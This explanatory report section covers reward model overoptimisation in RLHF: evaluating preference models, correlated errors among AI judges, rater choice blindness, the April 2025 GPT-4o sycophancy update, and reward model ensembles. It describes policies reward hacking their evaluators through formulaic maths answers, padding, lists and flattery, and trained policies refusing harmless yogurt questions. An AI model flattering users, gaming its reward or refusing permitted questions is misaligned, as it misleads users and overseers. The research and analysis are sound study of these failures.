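A preference model's accuracy partly predicts the quality of the final policy. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten preference models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. They used each in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, and measured how much of the possible gain in gold score a policy achieved when optimised against a proxy. The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. However, preference models with similar accuracy led to policies of quite different quality.

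Wen, Lou and colleagues tested preference models on answers from the policy that was to be trained, but this did not reliably help. The correlation between accuracy on the test and the outcome of training or sampling was slightly higher for reinforcement learning, at 0.65, but lower for best-of-n sampling, at 0.64. However, the answers came from the policy before training, so they could not include many of the answers that training would later favour. For reinforcement learning, accuracy predicted the outcome better when the preferred answers in the test were among the best by the gold score, which suggests that the choice of answers matters.

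*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that policies performed significantly worse after RLHF when the preference model and the policy had been trained on different prompts. Performance also dropped when the two came from different base models.

A better test would start from the results of actual training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) trained policies with different preference models, had users of Chatbot Arena compare the policies, and checked which measurements of the preference models had predicted the users' choices. This largely answers the complaint that accuracy is measured in isolation from training. But the test predicts human preference, so a preference model could do well on it by rewarding answers that people wrongly like.

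### A second model's opinion

Developers can also have a second preference model or an AI judge evaluate the new policy. How much this helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistake. If they wrongly accept bad answers at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept a bad answer is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If the two models each accept 20% of bad answers and their errors are independent, 4% of bad answers get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, 8% do.

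A correlation of 0.25 is realistic. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge the same true and false claims. After adjusting for some models' tendency to say yes, they found an average correlation of 0.25 between two models' errors, and both models accepted 13.3% of the false claims.

Choosing a judge from another model family helped little. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activations, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But both models in a cross-family pair still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another way of reading the activations, cross-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Picking a more accurate judge may therefore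 matter more than picking one from a different family.

Adding more judges has limited value too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges on 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. By a standard formula, k judges with an average error correlation of ρ are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges, which is about 2.2 for this panel. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

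These shared errors may have several causes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they were more common between models from the same developer, and between models that were individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Using a different kind of judge, such as a decision model, may not avoid the problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a commercial decision model. But the raters who supplied the correct answers sometimes disagreed, so some of the verdicts counted as errors may have been defensible.

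These studies concern fixed claims and grading tasks, not answers that a policy has learned to give because they score highly. Such answers might fool a second judge more often, or less often if they exploit a quirk that only the first judge has. For example, in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies trained to be harmless refused innocent questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The preference model used in training rewarded these refusals, but another one penalised them.

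So developers have a good reason to look at an answer when two preference models score it differently, but the answer may still be bad even if the scores agree. Models trained on the same raters' judgments are especially likely to agree on a mistake the raters made.

### New human labels

The most direct way to find where the preference model mispredicts raters is to have people judge the new policy's answers. If raters dislike the refusals about yogurt that the preference model scores highly, developers can add these judgements to its training data. But if raters like a bad answer, the new labels will make the preference model more confident that the answer is good.

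Flattery is a good example. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined how 11 models responded to people who described their own behaviour. The models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the poster to be at fault in every case, but on average 51% of the models' responses described the poster as not at fault.

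They then ran two experiments with about 800 people each. In one, participants read a flattering or a more critical answer to someone else's conflict and responded as if the conflict were their own. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a flattering or a more critical chatbot. In both experiments, people who got the flattering version were more convinced they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again.

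New labels from these participants would probably favour the flattering chatbot. People with no stake in the conflict might judge differently, as they did on Reddit, although the Reddit users were judging the poster's behaviour and not a chatbot's answer. Changing who rates the answers can therefore expose errors that more labels from the same people would repeat. But developers have no reason to look for other raters until they suspect that users' approval is a problem.

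Asking raters to confirm or explain their choices may not help much either. In March 2026 Wu tested this with 50 people recruited online, who each chose the better of two AI answers 20 times. After four of those choices, Wu presented the rejected answer on the next page as the one they had selected and asked them to explain why it was better. They did not notice 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91%.

One participant had picked an answer that referred to the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The substituted answer said that Lucifer was a planet. The participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

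This effect is called choice blindness, and it suggests that an explanation is weak evidence that a label records what the rater chose. In 69 of the 200 cases, though, the explanation matched the answer the person had originally chosen, so they seem to have remembered something about their choice, and the result does not mean that 91% of preferences are meaningless. The explanation matched the substituted answer in 42 cases and was too vague to match to either in 71. The page showed only one answer, whereas labelling tools often keep both on screen, which would make a swap easier to notice.

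The study also does not show how many labels in ordinary preference data are wrong. But if raters are least consistent when two answers are close, their mistakes could do more damage than random ones. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs that a preference model found hardest to separate, the retrained model reversed 40% of its choices on test pairs, compared with 23% when the labels were swapped on the easiest 30%.

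### Averages and rare faults

Even accurate judgements can miss a fault if there are too few of them. Suppose a developer compares a new policy's answers with the old policy's, and an equally good policy would win 50% of the time. The number of comparisons needed to detect a change is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · p(1 − p) / δ²

where p is the expected win rate and δ is the size of the change. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. This means that a developer would wrongly report a change 5% of the time when there was none, and would detect a real change of size δ 80% of the time.

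Detecting a drop in win rate from 50% to 48% takes about 4,900 comparisons. If the new policy is as good as the old one on 99% of prompts but loses every comparison on the other 1%, its win rate falls only to 49.5%. Detecting that drop takes about 78,000 comparisons, or about 1,300 hours of work at a minute each.

More comparisons will not reveal a fault on a few prompts if the policy has improved on the rest. If the new policy wins 52% of the time on 99% of prompts and never on the other 1%, its overall win rate is 51.5%. A larger sample would make the developer more confident, correctly, that the new policy is better on average, but the overall win rate would still not show the fault.

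Developers can solve much of this problem by testing different kinds of prompt separately. If they knew which prompts made up the 1%, six comparisons would be enough, because an equally good policy would lose all six only one time in 64. But they have to choose the right categories first. If they check 100 categories at a 5% significance level, they should also expect about five false alarms even if nothing has changed. OpenAI traced its models' goblins fairly easily because they were concentrated in one personality, but a fault can be spread across prompts that no existing category groups together.

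### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, shows how these problems can combine. The company withdrew the update within days and explained its mistakes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from a *New York Times* investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

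The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It does not explain how it turned the ratings into a reward, so the added reward may not have come from a standard preference model trained on comparisons.

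Engineers built many versions of the update and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a version known internally as HH was the clear winner. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day. The company's offline evaluations, which cover subjects such as maths, coding and personality, also generally looked good.

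OpenAI has experienced staff try each model before release, in what it calls a "vibe check". Some of them said that HH felt slightly off. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. But three employees told the *Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's behaviour had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. If they are right, the company had largely detected the fault and failed to act on it.

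OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though staff had discussed the risk and its guidelines for the model included avoiding it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI had to weigh its testers' impressions against favourable numbers, and it gave the numbers more weight.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users immediately complained that it was calling them geniuses. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the model replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

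The A/B tests suggest that this was mainly rater error. The reward seems to have correctly predicted that users would like the new answers, at least at first, but their approval was a poor guide to what OpenAI wanted. It is less clear why the reaction changed so quickly after release. Users may have tired of the flattery, or the people who complained may not have been the ones who rated the update well. Average ratings can't distinguish these explanations.

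The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The company kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. It had been in use since late March without a similar outcry, so people may notice a sudden increase in flattery more readily than a steady, moderate amount.

Averages were also a poor way to look for harm to vulnerable users. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test with 10,000 users would include only about seven such people, so their experiences would barely affect the average results. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms.

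After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. Developers can measure these problems once they look for them. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article from October 2026, reports that in OpenAI's targeted tests, sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5.

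But many users missed the older model's warmth. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reported that some users protested when OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, partly because they found its replacement cold. A developer who judged the newer models only by these reactions might conclude that reducing sycophancy had been a mistake.

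### Which exploits remain hard to detect

These checks catch many exploits. If a fault is obvious to anyone who reads the answer and affects 1% of answers, a developer has a 95% chance of seeing it by reading 299 randomly chosen answers, far fewer than 78,000 comparisons. Gibberish and refusals to discuss harmless topics such as yogurt are therefore easy to find, even if the preference model rewards them and the average score looks good.

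Tasks with known answers provide another strong check. In the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, raters' approval rose after RLHF while correctness barely changed, so comparing the two revealed the problem. But passing such a test is weak evidence about other kinds of answer. A model can solve maths problems correctly and still flatter people who ask for advice, as the GPT-4o update showed.

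The testers' unease about GPT-4o is the best evidence that expert judgement can catch what ratings miss. They knew what OpenAI wanted from the model and spent much longer with it than a user who gives a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. How much weight such warnings deserve in general is unclear, because OpenAI has not reported how often its testers object to updates that turn out to be fine. The change was also unusually large. The public noticed it almost at once, but a milder one might not have felt wrong to anyone.

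Errors in the preference model are hard to detect mainly when they are rare, or when developers rely on other models that share them. New human labels should reveal most of the common errors if people judge the new policy's own answers, although checking often enough may be expensive. The argument therefore does not show that overoptimisation is hard to detect in general.

The argument that the usual checks can miss reward hacking is much stronger when the hacking exploits rater error on questions without known answers. If raters like a fault or cannot check for it, and each answer looks reasonable on its own, the reward model's scores and the human ratings can both improve while the answers get worse. Mild flattery and slight overconfidence are likely examples. Developers can test for either, but they first have to suspect it and decide how much is acceptable.

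## Ensembles: using disagreement between several preference models

One preference model may overrate an answer that others would score correctly. Developers can therefore train several preference models, known as an ensemble, and compare their scores. If the models' errors are independent, an answer that exploits a flaw in one model will usually get ordinary scores from the rest. Developers can treat this disagreement as a warning. They can also combine the scores so that disagreement lowers the reward, which makes the language model less likely to learn to produce such answers.

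How well this works depends on how different the models' errors are. Panels of AI judges share many errors, and preference models trained on the same comparisons have even more in common.

### Four ways to combine scores

The simplest rule is to take the mean of the scores. The median, or middle score, is less sensitive to a single extreme score. The minimum counts only the lowest score. A fourth rule subtracts the standard deviation, which measures how much the models disagree, from the mean:

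combined score = m − s

m = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

s = √(((r₁ − m)² + … + (r_k − m)²) / k)

Here r₁ to r_k are the scores that k models give to one answer. Suppose five models score two answers, A and B:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 3.0, −0.5, 0.2, −0.3, 0.1 | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Median | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Minimum | −0.5 | 1.8 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −0.8 | 1.9 |

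Only one model scores A highly. Ranking by the mean would still put A above an answer that all five models scored at 0.4, even though four of them scored A lower than that. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean lowers A's score to −0.8, which is below all five models' scores for A.

The stricter rules can also reject a good answer. A may be an unusual but correct solution, and the model that gave it a score of 3.0 may be the only one that scored it correctly.

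B keeps nearly its full score under every rule, which is right if B is a good answer. But if B flatters the user and all five models have learned to reward flattery, none of these rules will correct its inflated score.

All the rules except the mean also need the models' scores to have a common zero. Because each model's zero is arbitrary, one of the five might add 10 to every score for a prompt. The mean then rises by 2 for every answer, and the ranking stays the same. But that model no longer affects the minimum, because its score is never the lowest. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean is worse, because the combined score falls when that model scores an answer higher. When one score is far above the other four, raising it by another point adds 0.2 to the mean but about 0.4 to the standard deviation.

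*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adding a small penalty to each preference model's training loss, proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores in a pair. Scores of 11 and 9 predict the same choice as scores of 1 and −1, but only the first pair is penalized. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) points out that adjusting each model's average score over the whole dataset would not be enough, because a model's offset can differ from prompt to prompt. Any remaining offsets look like disagreement, even if the models rank the answers identically.

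### A promising first result

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic test of ensembles against overoptimisation in language models, and its results were very encouraging. The researchers repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with open models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the proxy preference models in the main experiments had 44 million. In one version they reversed 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

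Each ensemble had five preference models trained on the same labels with the same settings. They differed only in the random starting values of their last layer and the order in which they saw the data. Coste and colleagues compared the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, s². They used a multiple of 0.5 for best-of-n sampling, which would give answer A above a score of −0.3.

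The experiments used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. The ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the average for a single preference model when the labels were correct, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. The gold score did not decline under the minimum or the variance rule, but it declined under the mean when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning, where the two cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it without a KL penalty. Adding a small penalty (β = 0.01) to these rules eliminated it with no notable loss of gold score. Eliminating it with a single preference model required a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

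Coste and colleagues also measured how much the five models disagreed about the policy's answers. With noisy labels, the variance of the models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained against their mean score, but only by about 20% when training penalised variance. The larger increase is what one would expect if the policy was exploiting errors in individual models.

An ensemble of four preference models did noticeably better than one of three, but adding a fifth helped little. Ensembles still helped when the preference models were larger or had more training data.

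This is good evidence that ensembles can correct errors that vary randomly from one training run to another. But raters' systematic mistakes are harder for an ensemble to handle than randomly reversed labels, because systematic mistakes can teach all five models to favour the same trait. Like other experiments with a gold model, this one could not measure rater error.

### Exploits that survived

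Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion, using human judgements and examining how the trained policies' answers had changed. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting parameters and the sample of text they learned from.

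They then fine-tuned each language model five times, with different seeds, for each of three tasks, which gave 25 preference models for each task and model size. Two of the tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant, used human comparisons. The third, writing news summaries that are consistent with the article, used labels for whether one text supports another.

The 25 models in each group were almost equally accurate on held-out data. For example, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and no group had a standard deviation above 1.2 points. A developer comparing the models in a group by accuracy would have had little reason to choose one over another.

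The models disagreed much more about the answers that optimisation favoured. When one model picked the best of several answers, the others scored its choice lower than it did, especially those with a different pretraining seed. This gap remained in larger models. When two models with different pretraining chose from the same 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time on both tasks with human comparisons. During reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, the models' rankings of the policy's answers also became less alike, particularly when the KL penalty was weak.

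Preference models that share their pretraining share many errors, so an ensemble of them is less useful than one whose models were pretrained separately. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the two kinds of ensemble using best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries. Each ensemble averaged the scores of five 3-billion-parameter models. Summaries chosen by an ensemble with different pretraining seeds beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% when only the fine-tuning seeds differed, and averaged 85.3% for single models.

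Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger preference model, trained on the same comparisons, to judge these contests. Because it could have shared the smaller models' errors, they also used PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on those comparisons. Ensembles did better than single models under both judges. But PaLM 2's judgments showed more cases in which the answers got worse as reinforcement learning moved the policy further from its starting point, so the larger preference model had probably missed some of the hacking.

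The choice of rule mattered less than the choice of models. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the others.

Even the ensembles with different pretraining rewarded several exploits:

- When the policy trained to be a helpful assistant, the share of its answers in a list format rose to about 50%. In the human comparisons, it was about 8% among both preferred and rejected answers.
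- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest sequence of characters that they shared with the post also doubled. The raters had only slightly favoured longer summaries and copying.
- News summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, since a summary that claims less has less to get wrong.

The lists look like model error, since raters chose answers with and without them at about the same rate. But Eisenstein and colleagues did not ask people to judge the new answers, so we can't easily tell how many of the longer summaries raters would have liked. They also tracked these traits only for ensembles that averaged the models' scores. The models may not have fully agreed about lists, because only three of the five led to such a high share of answers with lists when used alone. A stricter rule for combining scores might therefore have reduced the lists somewhat.

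Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to how ensembles behave on unfamiliar data. The models tend to disagree about close calls between answers like those in the comparisons, but they may all extend the same pattern to very different answers. For example, five preference models trained on answers of up to 150 words might all overrate 600-word answers, which would then score highly with little disagreement.

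In both experiments, an ensemble was usually better than a single preference model. The amount of hacking that remained differed, probably in part because of the use of a gold model. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained each policy roughly to convergence at each strength of KL penalty, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked scores over a fixed number of steps, which may have left some policies with more room to exploit the ensemble.

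### Why a larger ensemble may not help

A training procedure can produce different preference models depending on its random choices. Let r̄ be the average score that all these possible models would give an answer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if a policy is trained against the mean of n such models, drawn independently, its true reward converges to that of a policy trained against r̄ as n increases, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

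If the models' errors cancel, so that their average reward r̄ equals the true reward, a large enough ensemble leads to the best policy available under the KL penalty. Otherwise, it leads to the policy that would be best if r̄ were the true reward, so the policy reflects r̄'s errors.

To prove this, Monteiro Paes and colleagues first show that if two rewards give similar scores to the starting policy's answers, the policies that optimise them earn similar true rewards. They then use the fact that the mean of n independent models typically differs from r̄ by an amount proportional to 1/√n.

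The theorem does not show that a practical number of models is enough. The first step involves a constant that can be as large as e^(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest absolute score. If R is 2, this is about 55 when β is 1 but more than 10^18 when β is 0.1. These are worst cases, but they suggest that weak KL penalties could make even small differences between rewards matter.

Suppose preference models overrate a certain trick by one point on average, with a standard deviation of two points between training runs. The mean of four models will typically overrate it by between 0 and 2 points, and the mean of 100 models by between 0.8 and 1.2. Adding models reduces the random variation but not the average error of one point.

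This also helps to explain why different pretraining is useful. If all the models start from the same language model, r̄ includes that model's biases, and averaging over more fine-tuning runs cannot remove them. Pretraining several language models can cancel biases that differ between them, but not those that come from the kind of text they learn from, the architecture or the raters' comparisons. Rater error is especially hard to remove because every model in the ensemble learns to predict the same raters.

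Afrin and Shihab show how disagreement can give false reassurance about shared errors. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a part c that all k models share and a part u of its own, and that these parts are independent. If the models also have a common zero, then

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

average variance between the models' scores = Var(u) · (k − 1)/k

Only the second part, u, appears in the formula for disagreement. If five models share no error and Var(u) is 1, their disagreement is 0.8 and the variance of the mean's error is 0.2. If instead Var(c) is 1 and Var(u) is 0.1, their disagreement is 0.08 and the variance of the mean's error is 1.02. The models in the second ensemble disagree a tenth as much, but the error of their mean has about five times the variance.

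No analysis of the scores alone can show whether the five models judged answer B correctly. They all scored it at about 2.0, but it could be a good answer that deserves that score or a mediocre one, with a true quality of 0, that they all overrated by 2 points. Both possibilities produce the same scores, so telling them apart requires outside information about quality or an assumption about the models' errors.

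Afrin and Shihab also measured how much the errors of real evaluators overlap. In one test, four evaluators were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. This figure may be too low, because the researchers measured errors against another learned model's scores, and random noise in those scores looks like an error that all the evaluators share.

Another test used up to five evaluators to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. A small language model wrote the answers, and only about 3% were correct. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer. Averaging the five evaluators led to a correct choice for 10% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the single evaluator that had done best on separate problems. On average, using all five instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

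The other rules, including taking the minimum score and penalising disagreement, did not do significantly better than the mean. The ensemble reduced the exaggeration in the selected answers' scores more clearly than it improved the selection of answers. That helps anyone who reads the scores, but it is a limited defence against hacking.

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) found that using disagreement to choose new comparisons for humans to label worked no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that their preference models were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

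### A policy that fooled four evaluators

An ensemble of quite different models can still reward the same exploit. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on grade-school maths problems without telling it the correct answers. An AI evaluator read each solution and was asked "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigned to "Yes".

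When the policy acted as its own evaluator, its accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as high as when it was trained with the correct answers. But when Rentschler and Roberts continued training for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic. They contained empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer many times.

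They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators, which were the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy again found formulaic solutions that most evaluators accepted despite their wrong answers.

This result is stronger than it may seem, because averaging logarithms lets one very low probability reduce the reward a lot. If three evaluators assign a 99% probability to an answer being correct and the fourth assigns 1%, the ordinary average is about 75%, but averaging the logarithms gives the same reward as a probability of 31%. One evaluator that assigned a very low probability to the formulaic solutions could therefore have made them much less rewarding.

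The evaluators, though, were language models with a simple prompt, not preference models trained on human comparisons. One of them also changed along with the policy. Rentschler and Roberts did not test taking the minimum score or adding an explicit penalty for disagreement.

Supplying a few correct answers helped far more. When the policy again evaluated itself, but with the correct answers to 10% of the problems included in the evaluator's prompt, accuracy remained stable. Even supplying 1% largely prevented the collapse. This fits Afrin and Shihab's argument that outside information is needed to address shared errors, but developers can only use this remedy if they have answers they trust for some of the questions.

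### Cheaper ensembles

When the members of an ensemble share their pretraining, developers only have to fine-tune several copies of an existing model, which Coste and colleagues argue takes relatively little compute. Pretraining a separate language model for each member makes the ensemble more diverse but takes far more compute.

Developers might avoid some of this cost by starting from language models that other companies have already trained. The tests with one-word replies showed that preference models built on Gemma and Llama have different biases. But their scores would need a common scale as well as a common zero.

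Running an ensemble is also expensive, even if the members share their pretraining. Five preference models with 7 billion parameters each have 35 billion parameters in total, and all five have to score every answer during training. Several methods reduce this cost, but each gives up some diversity:

| Method | What developers must load to score answers | What can differ between members | Can members disagree? |
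|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pretraining | Every full model | Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Separate fine-tuning | Every full model | Fine-tuning | Yes |
| Low-rank adapters | One model and several small add-ons | The add-ons and last layers | Yes |
| Shared backbone | One model with several last layers | The last layers | Yes |
| Weight averaging | One model | Fine-tuning, before averaging | No |
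| Merged experts | One model | Some internal layers, before merging | No |

An ensemble of preference models needs the least compute and memory when its members share a backbone, meaning they use the same network except for the last layer, which contains a tiny fraction of the parameters. But if the shared network represents a padded answer and a thorough one in nearly the same way, it is hard for any of the last layers to score them differently.

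Low-rank adapters are small sets of extra parameters that change how a network processes text. Each usually adds less than 1% to the model's size, so five would add less than 5%. They save more memory than time, because each adapter changes the intermediate calculations, so the network has to run once for each ensemble member.

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods using ensembles of three 7-billion-parameter preference models. In best-of-n sampling, adapters did about as well as three separate models. The researchers could not load three separate models during reinforcement learning. Adapters did better there than a shared backbone, scoring 4.35 against 4.20 on a test of two-turn conversations, but each score had an uncertainty of about 0.1, so the difference on that test may be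 due to chance. As in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, a cautious rule for combining the models' scores did no better than taking the mean.

Adapters may still be too similar for their disagreement to be informative. Zhang and colleagues had to fine-tune the whole shared network on preference data before adding the adapters, because adapters alone did not work well. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* that ordinary adapter ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly, and they changed the training loss to make the adapters differ more.

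To do this, they stack the adapters' parameters into one matrix, A, and reward a high value of

‖A‖* / ‖A‖_F

where the numerator is the sum of the matrix's singular values and the denominator is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If two adapters each consist of the single row (1, 0), the ratio is 1. If they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 1.41. The ratio therefore rises as the adapters point in more different directions, and dividing by the overall size means that training cannot raise it just by making the parameters larger.

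Zhai and colleagues then subtracted the standard deviation of the members' scores from the reward, and report that this reduced overoptimisation as measured by a gold model. The new term makes the adapters' parameters differ, but adapters with different parameters can still reward the same trait, so they may not disagree about the answers that training will exploit.

Weight averaging combines the preference models' parameters instead of their scores. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned several copies of a model with different settings and data orders, then averaged each parameter across the copies. The resulting single preference model takes no more compute to run than any of the originals, and it memorised fewer wrong labels than an ordinary ensemble did.

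A policy trained against this averaged model beat one trained against a single preference model 79.4% of the time. Averaging more copies raised quality and delayed its decline, but did not prevent it. The same kind of AI labeller that supplied the training labels also judged which policy won, so the test could not reveal that labeller's mistakes.

Averaging parameters works only if the models share their pretraining, because the parameters of separately pretrained networks do not correspond to one another. It therefore rules out separate pretraining, the source of diversity that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful. The averaged model also produces only one score, so developers can no longer use disagreement as a warning.

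Fu and Xue (2026) instead merge parts of a single network in *UMM-RM*. They copy some of its layers into eight "experts". One expert processes every token, and the network selects which of the other seven to use for each token. After training the network on human comparisons, they merge the experts into one ordinary network, giving the expert that processes every token a weight of 75% and the other seven a combined weight of 25%.

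In tests with a 1.1-billion-parameter network, the merged model generally led to higher gold scores than ensembles of four separately fine-tuned models or a weight average of three, as long as the network used at least four of the seven optional experts at a time. But the gold score still fell after its peak. The gold model had learned from the same comparisons as the preference models, so it may have failed to detect some of the errors they shared. Giving the first expert a weight of 75% produced the highest peak, while 50% produced a better score at the end of training. A developer without a gold model would have had trouble choosing between these weights.

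## Conservative objectives: limiting how far training trusts the score

An ensemble can show that a score is uncertain, but developers still have to decide how much weight to give that uncertainty. They can lower an answer's score in proportion to its uncertainty, which researchers call pessimism. They can also keep the policy close to where it started, usually with a KL penalty, which doesn't require an estimate of uncertainty.

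The KL penalty and pessimism protect against different errors. The KL penalty penalizes any departure from the starting policy, whether or not the comparisons support it. Pessimism can allow a large change if there is good evidence for it, but it does little when the preference model is wrong and its estimated uncertainty is low.

### Staying close to the starting policy

The exact solution to the RLHF objective, given earlier, shows what the KL penalty does, and it takes only a few steps to derive. For a single prompt, the objective is

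Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Let π* be the solution, where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Training can't change Z, which depends only on the starting policy and the scores. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is π*.

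Suppose the starting policy gives one answer a small probability p, and all the other answers have the same score. In the optimal policy, the rare answer becomes as likely as all the others combined once its score exceeds theirs by about β · log(1/p). If p is one in a million, that is 13.8 points when β is 1 and 1.4 points when β is 0.1. This threshold depends on β and the answer's starting probability, but not on how reliable its score is.

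In Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Policies trained with different penalties had about the same gold score at the same KL divergence, and a stronger penalty only made them settle closer to the starting policy. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. This makes the proxy score even more misleading for a developer who has no other measure.

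Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their reinforcement learning algorithm also limited how far each update could move the policy from a recent version. This limit seemed to reduce overoptimisation more than the explicit penalty did, and they don't know why.

### A large exploit at a small divergence

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a policy close to its starting point is safe depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Financial returns are a well-known example. If the proxy scores of the starting policy's answers are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

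Such a policy copies the starting policy almost all the time and very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score. Suppose scores average about zero, and a policy raises the share of answers scoring above t to 5/t. This adds at least about 5 points to the average score. The KL divergence it takes depends on the tail:

| Threshold t | Share of answers above it | KL divergence if the tail is 1/t³ | KL divergence if the tail is e^(−t) |
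|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.49 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 5.0 |
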